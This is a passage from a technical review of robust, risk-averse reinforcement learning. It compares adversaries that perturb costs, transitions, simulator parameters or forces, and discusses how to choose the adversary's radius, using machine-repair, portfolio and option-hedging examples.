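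The budget explains why the overtime plan in the machine example had a risk of 8 when the agent applied CVaR once and 16 when it applied CVaR on both days. With a single budget of 5, the adversary uses all of it to make the breakdown certain. Overtime then has its ordinary mean cost of 4, and the repair brings the total to 8. With a new budget of 5 each day, the adversary also makes the expensive overtime certain, which raises the total to 16. Chow and colleagues credit Osogami with the earlier result that applying risk measures at every step corresponds to giving the adversary a new budget at every step.

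To minimise the CVaR of the total, they add the remaining budget to the state. Let $y$ be the fraction of worst outcomes that the agent averages over, which starts at $1-\alpha$. Without discounting, their recursion is

$$V(s,y)=\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\max_\xi\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\xi(s')\,V\big(s',y\,\xi(s')\big)\Big],$$

where the multipliers $\xi$ average 1 and are at most $1/y$. Chow and colleagues state that the solution is the lowest CVaR any policy can achieve. A small example, which is not from their paper, shows that it can be lower than that.

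A fair coin leads to one of two states. In the first, the agent chooses between a sure cost of 8 and a gamble with equal chances of costing 0 or 10. In the second, the cost is 4. Under CVaR at level 0.5, the sure cost gives a risk of 8. The gamble gives 7, because the worst half of outcomes then consists of 10 and 4 in equal parts. The recursion gives 6.5, because its adversary raises the probability of the first state to 0.625, where both actions have a risk of 8, and $0.625\cdot8+0.375\cdot4=6.5$. The recursion understates the risk because it lets the agent choose its action after the adversary has chosen the multipliers. A real agent has to commit to a policy first, and no policy has a risk below 7. The recursion doesn't have this problem when the policy is fixed.

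The game interpretation has remained in use. Rigter and colleagues adopted it in a 2021 method, according to *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), a paper on route planning for planetary rovers.

### Changing the transitions

In a robust Markov decision process, the adversary chooses transition probabilities from a given set, and the agent minimises its worst-case expected cost. The set is rectangular if the adversary's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for any other. The adversary can then solve a separate problem at each step, which allows a Bellman equation. Chow and colleagues note that without rectangularity the problem is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. Coache and Jaimungal's adversary has this rectangular structure, since it gets its full radius for every state and action.

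The adversary also knows which action the agent has taken, which can let it raise the agent's expected cost. Suppose the agent incurs a cost of 1 unless it guesses a coin toss correctly, and the adversary may set the probability of heads anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. An adversary that sees the guess can make it wrong with probability 0.7. If the adversary can't see the guess, an agent that picks heads or tails with equal probability is wrong half the time. Wang, Si and colleagues derive a Bellman equation for each case in *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (2024). They consider the informed adversary reasonable for portfolios, where the market may react to trades, and the uninformed one reasonable for a workshop whose customers arrive regardless of how fast it works. Against the uninformed adversary, the best policy may have to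 be random, whereas Coache and Jaimungal's policies are deterministic.

A Wasserstein limit can apply to the next state instead of the cost. Hou, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint*, show that the robust value, again without discounting, is then

$$c(s,a)+\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big[\lambda\delta+\mathbb E_{s'}\max_z\big(V(z)-\lambda\kappa(z,s')\big)\Big].$$

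For order 2, $\kappa$ is half the squared distance between two states and $\delta=\varepsilon^2/2$. For each sampled next state $s'$, the target uses the value of a nearby state $z$ with a higher value, minus a penalty for the distance. If the state is a single number and the value rises with slope $k$, the adversary adds $k\varepsilon$. It therefore adds more to actions that lead to regions where the value is steep, but it can never produce a value above that of the worst state.

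In *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019) let the adversary change a simulator's physical parameters, such as a pole's length or the floor's friction. They first tried an adversary that altered a neural network model of the transitions, but it found worst cases that were physically impossible, such as a pole changing its angle without any angular velocity. Changing the simulator's own parameters rules out such results.

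The limit applies to the average squared Wasserstein distance between the original and altered transitions. For small changes, this average is approximately quadratic in the parameter change, so the adversary's best step has a closed form. The step moves the parameters in the most harmful direction until it reaches the limit, much as $\varepsilon\gamma/\|\gamma\|$ does for costs. The agent then trains with ordinary value targets in the altered simulator. In simulated robot tasks with up to 21 changeable parameters, Abdullah and colleagues report higher average returns under altered physics than those of standard and earlier robust methods. One weakness is that they average the distance over states visited by a policy that acts at random. A robot moving at random seldom reaches the states of a running robot, so large changes to the transitions there hardly count towards the limit.

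### A trained opponent

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trains a second network to push simulated robots off balance. This opponent pushes a two-legged walker's feet, for example, and the maximum force it can apply determines its strength. Its reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed, and the two take turns training. The method computes the robot's value targets in the ordinary way, from transitions that include the pushes. It treats errors in the simulator as missing forces, so it represents a rougher floor as a force against the direction of motion.

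Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task from different random starting points. On four of five tasks, training against an opponent gave a higher average reward than standard training, even when nothing disturbed the robot in the test. The fifth task, balancing a pendulum, was too easy to show a difference. They describe using a stronger opponent as optimising for a worse percentile of outcomes, as CVaR does. This is only an analogy, because no formula links the opponent's maximum force to a CVaR level $\alpha$.

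Later work has mostly tried to make the opponent more reliable. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains a group of opponents but updates only the most harmful ones. When the whole group was updated, the agent did poorly even against the worst opponent it had trained with. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) addresses the risk that the opponent learns faster than the agent and makes training unstable. It has the agent minimise the ratio of its total cost to the total squared disturbance, so the opponent benefits from a larger disturbance only if the cost rises by a larger factor than the squared disturbance. An adversary with an explicit solution isn't trained, so it can't learn faster than the agent, although its value targets still depend on learned estimates.

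### Outcomes that the reference excludes

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the altered probabilities $q_i$ from the reference probabilities $p_i$ is $\sum_i q_i\ln(q_i/p_i)$. It is infinite if any outcome has $p_i=0$ and $q_i>0$. Within a limit $r$, the largest expected cost is the entropic value-at-risk,

$$\inf_{t>0}\ \frac1t\Big(\ln\mathbb E_P\big[e^{tX}\big]+r\Big),$$

and the worst-case probabilities are usually proportional to $p_ie^{tx_i}$, where $x_i$ is the cost of outcome $i$. The factor $e^{tx_i}$ can be enormous, but it can't turn a probability of zero into anything else. A critic for this adversary would learn the logarithm of an average of exponentials, with the cost-to-go in place of $X$.

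For the machine, a limit of 0.22 lets the adversary raise the probability of a breakdown from 0.2 to 0.5. At a limit of $\ln5\approx1.61$, the adversary can make the breakdown certain, which raises the expected cost to 10. Larger limits don't raise it further. If the reference is a sample of past costs, this adversary can't put probability on costs above the highest in the sample, but a Wasserstein adversary can.

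The Kullback–Leibler adversary can, however, raise the expected cost more than the Wasserstein adversary. For a Pareto distribution, the expectation of $e^{tX}$ is infinite for every positive $t$, so any positive limit on the divergence allows an infinite expected cost. A Wasserstein adversary of order 2 raises the mean by only $\varepsilon$.

The chi-square divergence, $\sum_i(q_i-p_i)^2/p_i$, also confines the adversary to outcomes in the reference. Clavier, Allassonnière and Le Pennec (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Risk-averse formulation*, use it to justify a simple rule. In terms of costs, the worst case within a limit $r$ is

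$$\mu+\sqrt r\,\sigma ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the reference mean and standard deviation. (They print $r$ instead of $\sqrt r$, although their proof leads to the square root.) Their critic learns the ordinary distribution of total rewards, and the agent chooses actions with a penalty on its standard deviation.

The equality requires all reweighted probabilities to be nonnegative, and Clavier and colleagues prove it only for limits of at most 1. Their experiments used penalties of up to 5 standard deviations on simulated robots and up to 7 on a pole-balancing task. For the machine, a penalty of 5 gives $2+5\cdot4=22$, more than twice the highest possible cost. The formula then matches the saturated risk of the fixed-moment adversary and has the same defect. The free lottery ticket from that section, with a mean cost of $-0.1$ and a standard deviation of 0.3, gets a positive risk at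 any penalty above a third, which makes it worse than no ticket. Clavier and colleagues trained the simulated robots at normal mass and tested them at between half and double that mass. Suitable penalties made the robots more robust. This result supports penalising variable returns, but at these penalties it doesn't test protection against a chi-square adversary.

### A radius that shrinks as the agent learns

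In August 2026, Ganguly and Křetínský, in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, replaced the Kullback–Leibler limit in entropic value-at-risk with a Wasserstein limit of order 1 on the next state:

$$\sup_{Q\,:\,W_1(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q[X] .$$

For small radii, this equals the mean plus $\varepsilon$ times the steepest increase in loss per unit of distance between states, provided the adversary can move enough probability between the states where that increase occurs. The adversary can't change a sure loss, because every state it could move probability to has the same loss, so the measure is normalised, unlike the robust risk of a cost-distribution adversary with the same order of distance.

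They checked the formulas with an optimisation program on five states. Raising the loss of a state with zero reference probability from 50 to 1,000 left the entropic value-at-risk unchanged but raised the Wasserstein measure by 807.5, which is 85% of the increase in loss. When the loss reaches 1,000, the adversary must therefore give that state a probability of at least 0.85, so the size of the effect reflects the radius as much as the choice of distance.

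*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, by the same two researchers, compares three limits on a transition near a cliff. The fall has zero reference probability, and the value, where higher is better, is 57.5 without an adversary:

| Type of limit, set to 0.25 | Worst-case value | Probability moved to the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | −345.0 | 0.40 |
| Total variation | −217.5 | 0.25 |
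| Kullback–Leibler divergence | −3.4 | 0 |

Total variation is the amount of probability moved, regardless of how far it moves. A limit of 0.25 means something different in each row, so the worst-case values don't show which type of limit is more cautious. The zero in the last row would remain at any finite limit. In the researchers' own table, the total variation adversary also reaches the fall, although they write that only the Wasserstein adversary does.

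Both papers make the radius proportional to the entropy of the agent's belief about which of several types of environment it is in. Entropy measures how evenly the belief is spread, so the radius shrinks as the agent learns. In one example, an agent can sprint or crawl across a bridge. Reaching the other side gives a reward of 100, and falling gives −1,000. Sprinting reduces the reward by 1 but leads to a fall if conditions are hostile. Crawling reduces it by 20 and is always safe. The agent sprints once it assigns benign conditions a probability above $1081/1100\approx0.983$.

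An agent without an adversary switches at the same belief, $b = 1081/1100$, above which $-1001+1100b$ exceeds 80. Near that belief, the adversary subtracts the same amount from the values of both actions, as a constant radius does in the cost-distribution problem. At a belief of 0.5, the adversary lowers the value of crawling from 80 to −682, although crawling is safe in both types of environment.

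Ganguly and Křetínský also simulated 4,000 drone flights through a canyon with uncertain wind. Their planner was about as safe as one with a fixed worst-case attitude and earned higher returns. However, a planner that averaged over its beliefs was almost as cautious, and they acknowledge that the difference was small. They expect a larger benefit when the beliefs are wrong, but entropy is low for any confident belief, even a wrong one. As the agent becomes certain of one type, the radius falls to zero, and the Wasserstein adversary also loses the ability to introduce a disaster that this type excludes.

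### What the single number hides

The adversaries differ in what they alter, what limits them and how the agent computes its value targets:

| Adversary | What it alters | Limit | Value target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coache and Jaimungal | Distribution of the cost-to-go | Wasserstein distance, optionally with fixed moments | Sampled cost-to-go, moved to its worst-case quantile |
| Chow and colleagues | Transition probabilities | Product of multipliers along a path | Reweighted next values, with the remaining budget in the state |
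| Hou and colleagues | Next state | Wasserstein distance | Value of a worse state nearby, minus a price for distance |
| Abdullah and colleagues | Simulator parameters | Average Wasserstein distance | Ordinary target in the altered simulator |
| Pinto and colleagues | Forces on the robot | Maximum force | Ordinary target under the opponent's pushes |
| Clavier and colleagues | Probabilities of total rewards | Chi-square divergence | Ordinary target, with a penalty when choosing actions |

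A cost-distribution adversary doesn't identify the physical change that causes the harm. If the machine's worst-case breakdown costs 20, its owner can't tell whether the repair or the backlog is the problem. By contrast, Pinto and colleagues can see where their adversary pushes the robot and strengthen it there.

The worst case may also be a cost distribution that no transition model could produce. For a risk-neutral agent, the adversary in the first section raised every cost by 4.47, even on days when the machine survived. If surviving costs nothing and a breakdown costs 10, changing the probability of a breakdown cannot raise the cost of surviving. The adversary can also assign different prices to the same repair in two similar states, whereas Abdullah and colleagues' adversary must use the same physical parameters in every state.

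The cost-distribution adversary's problem is one-dimensional and has an explicit solution. By contrast, Hou and colleagues' target requires searching for a worse state around every sampled one, and Abdullah and colleagues must run many altered simulations before each policy update. A cost-distribution adversary can also work with a simulator whose parameters are fixed.

Costs also have a natural unit of distance, which states often lack. In the bridge example, the distance between reaching the other side and falling is 1 because the designers chose that number. Halving it would let the adversary shift twice as much probability from one to the other at the same radius.

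## An adversary too weak or too strong

After choosing a type of adversary, a designer must also choose its radius. An agent trained with a radius near zero prepares only for the reference distribution, while a very large radius makes it prepare for costs that have little to do with its environment. Coache and Jaimungal's portfolio experiment shows how a learned policy changes between these extremes.

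### Eight stocks and a growing radius

Coache and Jaimungal trained agents to divide wealth among eight stocks, using CVaR at levels 0.1 and 0.2. At these levels, CVaR averages the worst 90% and 80% of outcomes, so the risk aversion is mild. As the radius grew, the learned portfolios moved towards an equal split and the profit fell.

The paper reports no test of these policies in a market that differs from the simulator. The experiment therefore shows the loss in performance from robustness when the reference model is right, but not the benefit when the model is wrong.

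The theory partly explains the result. Once the fixed-moment adversary saturates, the risk is the mean plus $\sigma_\gamma$ standard deviations, where $\sigma_\gamma$ is 1/3 for CVaR at 0.1 and 1/2 for CVaR at 0.2. For normally distributed costs, ordinary CVaR has the same form, with multiples of 0.195 and 0.350 instead. In a one-period problem with such costs, a saturated adversary therefore only increases the weight on the standard deviation.

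Suppose an investor chooses between two uncorrelated stocks with normally distributed returns. Both have a standard deviation of 0.1. The better one has an expected return of 2% and the other 0.

| CVaR level | Adversary | Charge per unit of standard deviation | Weight on the better stock | CVaR level with the same charge and no adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 0.195 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
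| 0.1 | Saturated | 0.333 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | None | 0.350 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | Saturated | 0.500 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

At level 0.1, the adversary moves the investor from a single stock to a mixed portfolio, and the expected return falls from 2% to about 1.5%. This matches the direction of change in the experiment. But the weight stops at 0.73 however large the radius is, and an investor using CVaR at level 0.19 with no adversary would hold the same portfolio.

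Saturation leads to an equal split only in special cases, such as when all stocks have the same expected return, standard deviation and pairwise correlation. If two uncorrelated stocks have equal expected returns but standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, the best weight on the safer one is 0.80 with or without this adversary. Coache and Jaimungal list each stock's mean and standard deviation but not the correlations, so a reader can't calculate the saturated portfolio from the article alone.

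The training method may also favour equal weights. The policy network ends with a softmax function to produce positive weights that sum to 1, and before training these weights are usually nearly equal. The policy's learning rate is also very small and falls to about a twelfth of its initial value by the end of training. A policy that has learned too little would therefore still be close to an equal split. The error in the printed policy gradient also favours equal weights, because it overweights spread. Retraining with the corrected gradient, starting from a policy concentrated in one stock, would help to separate these explanations.

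### Hedging an option after the market changes

In *Robust Risk-Aware Option Hedging*, Wu and Jaimungal (2023) tested policies in a changed market. Their agent sells an option to buy a share for 10 in a year, and trades the share up to 50 times to offset possible losses. The option is either a knock-in, which takes effect only if the share price falls below 8.5 during the year, or a knock-out, which becomes worthless if that happens. They use the trained adversary of Jaimungal and colleagues.

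In the training market, volatility reverts quickly to its long-run level and tends to rise when the price falls. For the test, Wu and Jaimungal cut the speed of reversion from 3 to 1 and weakened the correlation between price and volatility from −0.5 to −0.1. Trading costs 1% of the amount traded. They compared the robust strategy with the Black–Scholes hedge, which uses the classical formula for how many shares to hold. For each strategy, they set the option's price so that the average loss in the worst fifth of outcomes was 0.5 in the training market.

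| Option | Hedge | Price | Average loss in the worst fifth, changed market | The same loss if both charged the Black–Scholes hedge's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock-in | Robust | 0.323 | 0.680 | 0.688 |
| Knock-in | Black–Scholes | 0.314 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Knock-out | Robust | 1.168 | 0.512 | 0.567 |
| Knock-out | Black–Scholes | 1.114 | 0.610 | 0.610 |

All four losses exceed the target, but the robust strategy comes closer to it. The last column, which follows from cash additivity, removes the effect of the higher price. For the knock-out option, the higher price accounts for more than half of the robust strategy's advantage.

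The remaining advantage need not come from robustness, because the Black–Scholes hedge ignores trading costs when it sets the number of shares, whereas the learned strategy takes them into account. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, hedges options on two Chinese stock indices and updates its beliefs about the market before each trade. One version applies CVaR to the uncertainty about the model, and another averages over it. Both had smaller total losses than Black–Scholes hedging, which lost 454.86 yuan in one experiment and 253.25 in the other. Since the version without added pessimism also lost less, beating Black–Scholes is weak evidence for robustness.

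Wu and Jaimungal also compare robust and non-robust learners, using a U-shaped weighting that puts 70% of the weight on the worst tenth of outcomes and 30% on the best tenth. They trained both learners with trading costs of 1% and tested them at 7%. The robust learner gave up some of the largest gains, but it reduced its losses and did better by its own risk measure. However, any strategy that trades less has an advantage when trading costs rise sevenfold.

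A more basic difficulty is that all the experiments use a Wasserstein distance of order 1, so the radius of 0.02 limits only the average size of the adversary's changes. Under CVaR of the worst fifth, the adversary's best move is to lower each of those outcomes by $0.02/0.2=0.1$. This raises the risk by 0.1 for every hedge, so the exact robust problem has the same solution as the ordinary one. With the U-shaped weight, the adversary lowers the worst tenth by 0.2, which raises the risk by 0.14, again for every hedge.

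Yet the learned robust and non-robust strategies differ. Under CVaR, the robust agent hedges more when the share price is below 10 and less when it is above. Under the U-shaped weight, the non-robust agent buys shares after a knock-out to profit from their expected growth, while the robust agent holds none. These differences must come from approximations in training or from chance. One possible source is the adversary's small, smooth network. It can't shift the worst outcomes and leave a sudden gap, so it may stretch the lower tail instead, and an agent can reduce that harm by narrowing its outcomes. The same objection applies to the ten-asset experiment of Jaimungal and colleagues, which also used order 1. The exact adversary in that experiment adds 7.5 times the radius to every portfolio's risk, so it gives no reason to move towards an equal split.

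Training with an imperfect adversary may still produce useful strategies, but the nominal radius is then a poor measure of how robust they are. The policy can also change abruptly. In the non-robust problem, Wu and Jaimungal found that the agent speculates on the share as well as hedging unless the parameter that sets the weight on losses is above about 0.84 for the knock-in option and 0.81 for the knock-out option. They explain the jump by considering an agent with no barrier option to hedge. Doubling its position doubles its risk, whether that risk is positive or negative, so the best choice is either no position or the largest one allowed. Near such a threshold, a slightly stronger adversary could change the policy completely.

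### What a wrong radius costs

An adversary that is too weak leaves the agent exposed to errors in the reference. If the adversary is limited only by distance from the reference, and the radius is constant, a risk-averse agent gets no additional protection, however large the radius is. The fixed-moment adversary can change the policy, but using it means assuming that the estimated mean and variance are correct.

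For stocks, the estimated mean return is especially doubtful. Coache and Jaimungal fitted their simulator to about 15 months of prices. If a stock has an annual volatility of 40%, its average return over 15 months estimates the expected annual return with a standard error of about 36 percentage points. Daily prices improve the estimate of volatility, but not the estimate of the mean. An agent may therefore favour a stock because of a lucky year, and an adversary that keeps the mean fixed can't represent that error.

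The fixed-moment adversary can't alter the cost of an action that looks riskless in the simulator. In the two-day machine example, a contractor clears a backlog for exactly 6, while overtime has a CVaR of 12 at level 0.8. Suppose the contractor fails to turn up one time in ten, and the cost is then 20. The contractor's true CVaR is 13, so overtime is better. But the simulator leaves out this failure and gives the contractor's cost a variance of zero, so the cost stays at 6 and the agent hires the contractor at any radius.

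For other actions, the same radius can be large or small depending on the standard deviation of the cost. The saturation threshold is proportional to that standard deviation. For normally distributed costs and CVaR at 0.1, it is 0.91 standard deviations. A radius of 0.05 has these effects:

| Standard deviation of the cost | Radius in standard deviations | Added to the risk | Increase in the charge for spread | Remaining slope of the reference |
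|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | – |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.0069 | 71% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0107 | 55% | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.0122 | 31% | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.0129 | 17% | 0.90 |

The adversary completely replaces the reference's shape in the second row but barely changes it in the last. It also adds almost the same amount to the two most variable costs, so it has little effect on the choice between them. A radius proportional to the standard deviation would treat all these costs alike. But for normal costs, the adversary would then only raise the penalty per unit of standard deviation, which the designer could do by choosing a higher CVaR level.

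Too strong an adversary makes the agent ignore differences that it should consider. For example, a second action might cost 4 with probability 0.8 and yield a profit of 6 with probability 0.2. It has the same mean cost (2) and standard deviation (4) as running the machine, but its CVaR at level 0.8 is 4 rather than 10. From a radius of about 4.9 onwards, both actions have a robust risk of 10. If the second action cost 0.1 more in every outcome, an agent with such a radius would reject it and run the machine, accepting a one-in-five chance of a cost of 10. The agent may also refuse profitable actions, such as the free lottery ticket.

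Over many steps, even mild pessimism accumulates. Suppose an agent's costs are normal and independent over 12 periods, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in each. The recursion adds up the separate charges for spread, which grow in proportion to 12. The standard deviation of the total grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{12}$. One can therefore ask which CVaR level, applied once to the total cost without an adversary, would give the same risk:

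| CVaR level at each step | Equivalent level for the total, no adversary | Equivalent level for the total, saturated adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

An agent that ignores only the best fifth of outcomes at each step can thus evaluate a six-month period as if it counted only the worst tenth of outcomes. A designer who judges the radius by its effect on a single step will miss this.

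### Choosing a radius

One approach is to decide which errors matter and calculate how far they move the costs. Suppose the designer of the machine example suspects that the breakdown probability is 0.3 instead of 0.2. With a distance-only adversary, several reasonable rules give very different radii:

| Rule | Radius |
|---|---|
| The ball must contain the altered distribution | 3.16 |
| The radius must cover the changes in the mean and standard deviation | 1.16 |
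| The worst-case mean must reach the altered mean of 3 | 1 |
| The worst-case CVaR at 0.8 must reach the altered CVaR of 10 | 0 |

The last radius is zero because the worst fifth of outcomes already consists entirely of breakdowns. Under the first rule, the adversary can always choose the suspected distribution, but it can also choose much worse ones. At a radius of 3.16, the robust CVaR is 17.1, whereas the CVaR under the suspected error stays at 10.

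The second rule suits a designer who can ask experts for bounds on the mean and standard deviation but not for a whole distribution. In this case, the rule gives a ball that is too small to contain the suspected distribution. The designer could also use such bounds without a radius. If the mean is at most 3 and the standard deviation at most 4.58, the CVaR at level 0.8 is at most $3+2\cdot4.58\approx12.2$ for any distribution. This bound again does not depend on the shape of the reference.

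The designer can use a test environment to judge the policies themselves instead of their reported risks. The designer alters the simulator in several plausible ways, trains an agent for each candidate radius and compares the agents' risks in the altered simulators. This shows whether a larger radius improves the policy or only raises the reported risk. The designer should keep some altered simulators out of the selection, because the chosen radius may suit only the changes used to choose it. The main drawback is computing time. Each run of Coache and Jaimungal's algorithm takes 24 hours, so five radii with three random starts each would take 15 days if run one after another.

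If the main concern is sampling error, the radius can be chosen from the data. In their paper on symmetric and single-peaked worst cases, Liu and colleagues test a bootstrap method for a single decision. From a sample of $n$ observations, they draw $n$ with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the observations. They use the drawn sample as the reference and find the smallest radius at which its worst-case CVaR is at least the CVaR of the observations left out. After 500 draws, they choose the smallest radius that suffices in 95% of them. They assume the true mean and variance are known and require the adversary to match them.

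They repeated the whole procedure on 1,000 samples from each of five distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The CVaR level is 0.975. With 1,000 observations per sample, the results were as follows, where coverage is the percentage of samples in which the worst-case CVaR was at least as high as the true one:

| True distribution | Median radius | A radius exists | Coverage, no shape limit | Coverage, symmetric | Coverage, symmetric and single-peaked |
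|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.09 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.14 | 100% | 100% | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Laplace | 0.13 | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Two peaks, symmetric | 0.08 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Lognormal | 0.30 | 78.7% | 78.7% | 0% | 0% |

For the first four distributions, coverage without a shape limit was 100%, above the 95% target for the draws, so the selected radii were larger than needed to meet that target. With an exactly normal reference, a radius of 0.09 raises the CVaR by about 0.52, from 2.34 to 2.86, whereas the usual one-sided 95% margin for sampling error would be about 0.17. In practice the increase is somewhat smaller, because the adversary uses part of the radius to bring the sample's mean and variance to their true values.

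Correct shape limits made the worst cases less extreme. For the first three distributions, requiring symmetry lowered the average worst-case CVaR by 6.7% to 10.0%, and also requiring a single peak lowered it by less than another 1%. Wrong shape limits usually left the adversary with no permitted distribution. In a separate calculation with a less skewed lognormal reference, the nearest symmetric distribution with the same mean and variance was 0.52 away, and saturation began at 0.93, so the useful radii lay between those values. A radius chosen without accounting for the shape limit can easily fall below 0.52.

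Without a shape limit, the method also failed on some lognormal samples. No distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has a CVaR above 6.24 at this level. The lognormal's true CVaR is only 4.38, but the left-out observations provide only about nine values for the worst 2.5%. In about a fifth of the samples, the average of these values exceeded 6.24 in more than 5% of the draws, so no radius could meet the target. The method is least reliable for heavy-tailed costs, which are often why a robust agent is needed.

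For a learning agent, a radius bootstrapped from millions of simulated price paths would shrink almost to zero, even if the simulator were wrong. A designer would instead have to resample the market data, refit the simulator each time and measure how much the cost-to-go distributions change. The resulting radius would depend on the state, because some market conditions are rare in the data.

In the simulations with normal data, the median radius was 0.18 with 250 observations, 0.09 with 1,000 and 0.065 with 2,000. These results suggest that the radius should roughly halve when the amount of real data quadruples. The joint distribution of eight stock returns is much harder to estimate. The typical Wasserstein distance between a sample and the true distribution falls in proportion to $n^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as much data.

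Reducing the radius as the agent gains experience can reduce the performance lost to excessive caution, as it did in Ganguly and Křetínský's simulated drone flights. The schedule must respond to evidence, though. If a designer simply starts with a small radius and increases it later, training may be more stable, but the final radius still determines which policy is best, so the designer still has to decide how strong the adversary should be.
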